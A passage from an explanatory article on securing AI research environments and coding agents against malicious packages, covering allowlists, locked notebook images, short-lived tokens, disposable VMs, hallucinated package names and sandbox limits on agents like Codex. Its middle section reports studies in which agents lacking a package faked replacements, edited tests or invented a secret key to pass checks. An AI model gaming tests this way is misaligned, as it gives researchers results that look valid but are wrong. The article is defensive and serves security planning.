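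This is a security executive's view, and it includes no figures on lost time or complaints from researchers. Clinton mentions the allowlist only for agents' traffic, so people working on the same machines may have wider access. Researchers would probably face delays on slow connections, be unable to work offline, and have to make a request each time they need a dataset from an unfamiliar site. Research needs more of these sites than ordinary software work does, so a fast way to add a destination is almost as important as the list itself.

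The protection an allowlist gives also depends on what the permitted services can do. The Nx Console malware sent stolen data to the attacker's servers, through GitHub's interface and through DNS lookups. A company that allows `github.com` allows uploads to anyone's GitHub repository, because a simple filter checks the site's name but not the account. To prevent this, the company needs a proxy that inspects the traffic and permits only the company's own GitHub organization. DNS queries should go through a company server that refuses unknown names.

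**Notebook environments built from the company repository** provide the missing record of what each session began with. The notebook server starts an image that the build service has made from reviewed code and locked packages, instead of a bare Python installation. Common libraries are already installed, which saves researchers time. When they need another package, a strict version of this setup requires them to add it to a file, rebuild the image and restart the kernel, and a restart can mean reloading hours of work.

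A milder version permits installs during a session but records them. If a notebook runs in the environment of a project that uses uv, this cell installs fastgrid and also writes its version and hash to the lockfile:

```
!uv add fastgrid
```

It takes no longer to type than the pip command. The server can save the lockfile and a list of the versions the kernel has actually loaded with the notebook, to catch the stale gridparse from the earlier example. If a notebook feeds into a paper or a training decision, the researcher should finish by restarting the kernel in a fresh copy of that environment and running every cell in order.

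**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen login. GitHub's command-line tool keeps a login token that any program running as the user can obtain by reading a file, running the tool or searching the tool's memory. The attacker was still using the Nx contributor's token more than four days after stealing it. A one-hour token would have expired by then, although malware still on the machine might have fetched a new one. A short lifetime wouldn't have prevented the first misuse, which came less than a minute after the install, so tokens also need narrow permissions.

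Short-lived tokens require researchers to log in repeatedly, and jobs fail overnight when a token expires, unless the company provides automatic renewal. Password managers also help protect tokens because they can supply a token to one command at a time. But the malicious Nx Console extension could also read a 1Password vault if the user had an active session. Nx now forbids direct use of GitHub's tool on developers' machines.

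**Disposable environments** keep credentials out altogether. UW SSEC recommends installing packages in containers or virtual machines without SSH keys, cloud logins or settings files that contain secrets. A researcher trying code from a new paper can start a fresh environment, run the code on public data and delete everything afterwards. The drawbacks are repeated setup, larger downloads and, for GPU work, the need for a spare GPU that the environment can use.

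Containers start faster than virtual machines but share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system, not a notebook's Python process). Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026, let any ordinary user take full control of a machine, and code in a container could use the flaw to break out. A virtual machine is therefore the better choice for code from strangers, even though it takes an extra minute to start. The researcher also has to copy the results out without the code, which is easy for a table of scores but harder for a model checkpoint that may itself contain code.

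### Coding agents as installers

Like a researcher working in a notebook, a coding agent that hits an import error installs the missing package and continues. It does this perhaps dozens of times an hour, and nobody has to approve the package first. The agent may also try to install a package whose name it made up and an attacker has registered.

Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026) gave five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming prompts each to measure how often they invent package names. A package counted as invented only if it was absent from the live registries when the model named it.

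| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

In a 2024 test with the same prompts, an average of 5.2% of the package names that commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. In the new test, the open model, DeepSeek, did no worse than the commercial ones. Every model invented names more often for Python than for JavaScript, which is a problem for AI research because much of it uses Python. 104 invented names were common to all five models, so an attacker who registers one of them could catch users of several companies' models.

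Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 appeared on a registry within about six months. One of the 25 was malware, but most probably are not. A set of 10,000 package mentions would contain 360 to 500 invented names, and if every invented name were equally likely, four to six of them would lead to a package that somebody had since registered. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

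None of the five is a leading model at the end of 2026, and the test covered single answers without tools. An agent that can search the registry may avoid most of these mistakes, but checking that a name exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt (2026)* found that half the names invented by small models running on users' own machines already belonged to low-quality or look-alike packages on PyPI. An agent that responds to an installation error by trying similar names therefore risks installing one of these packages.

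The problem is worse for repository names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) asked six models for the GitHub addresses of ten repositories from 2025. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of runs, compared with 0.9% for repositories from before 2019. In 27% of the runs on recent projects, an attacker could have registered the invented address. The models were again answering from memory, but a researcher who asks an agent to "clone the code from that new paper" is making the same kind of request. The agent should take the address from the paper itself.

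A curated mirror blocks invented package names unless somebody has approved them, and the security team can see from the log of refused requests which names the agents make up. But if an agent is refused a package it needs, it may be able to pass the tests only by writing a fake replacement or changing the tests. Matter gave agents repositories where this was the case because they couldn't get a required package, for example one on a private server.

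In SetupX, a research system for setting up repositories, the model Qwen3.5 Plus cheated in all 16 runs that had no rule against cheating. When its instructions included an explicit rule, it still cheated in 15 of 24 runs. When the rule was in the repository's contributor guide, which many agents never opened, it cheated in 21 of 24. In another test, an agent that lacked a secret key invented one, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected answer to match.

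This may harm research more than a failed install would, because the experiment seems to work but the results are wrong. Matter found a remedy. In a simpler system, with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of two models cheated in 16 runs. Applying this to the existing systems took more work, and one of them also needed a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. An AI developer should therefore give its agents a tool for requesting a blocked package, and treat a request as an acceptable way to end the task. A program can also check that each imported package came from the mirror and not from a file the agent wrote.

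### Limits on the agent's environment

Since written rules work unreliably, the stronger controls are around the agent. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes the limits on its own employees' use of its coding agent, Codex:

- Codex has to run in a sandbox that either is read-only or allows changes only in approved folders.
- A managed network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages.
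- Harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run without approval, while dangerous ones can be blocked.
- Users can't override the settings that administrators mark as requirements.
- Logs record prompts, approvals, tool results and network decisions, which helps the security team understand why an agent did something.

A second AI agent approves some requests to go beyond the sandbox, so that people are interrupted less often. Its approval of `pip install fastgrid` is only as reliable as its information about fastgrid. Package installs should go through the mirror whoever approves them, so that the company's scanning and delay still apply. OpenAI published this description five days before its TanStack report, a reminder that strict rules for agents don't protect employees who run installers by hand.

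According to OpenAI's documentation, the cloud version of Codex installs the dependencies the user has specified during a setup phase with network access, then starts the agent. If the agent runs without network access, it can't add a package on its own, and a reviewer can read the full list of packages before it starts. This suits a bug fix in an existing project better than open-ended research. For research, allowing the agent to connect only to the mirror is a reasonable compromise.

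Companies should also restrict who can start an agent. UW SSEC reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw in the tools that run Claude Code and Codex in GitHub's pipelines. Both tools accepted requests from any account whose name ended in "[bot]", and an outsider's application could have such a name. More than 12,000 public workflows used the Claude tool.

### Do strict controls drive researchers away?

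If an approved machine is slow and restrictive, researchers may do the work on a personal laptop or a rented GPU, where the company has no package mirror, no delay on new versions and no logs. This would be worse than a loose policy on machines it can monitor. The concern is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. VentureBeat cites a 2026 Verizon report in which 67% of employees used AI tools through non-company accounts. That figure shows how common unmanaged tools are, but not that controls led employees to use them.

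Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, recalls that before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, its users there had to either approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or let the agent run everything without restrictions. OpenAI built the sandbox so that routine commands could run safely without approval. Researchers have less reason to avoid a control that can limit damage without requiring their approval.

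Anthropic has taken a similar approach with employees outside its technical teams. Clinton describes prompts that steer them towards an internal platform for hosting simple applications, so they don't set up services elsewhere. For researchers, the equivalent is a disposable machine with a GPU, wide internet access and no company credentials, available within a minute or two. It gives them a legitimate place to try an unfamiliar repository and costs the company much less than an infected laptop.

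Another reply is that a personal machine is of limited use if it can't reach the company's data, models and clusters. This is true for large training runs but not for work on public datasets or small open models, which a researcher can do almost anywhere. The resulting code can still be reviewed when it comes back to the company repository. A company login saved on a personal laptop is a bigger danger, because malware there can use it without any review. Companies should therefore refuse logins from devices they don't manage, and check how long researchers wait for an approved alternative.
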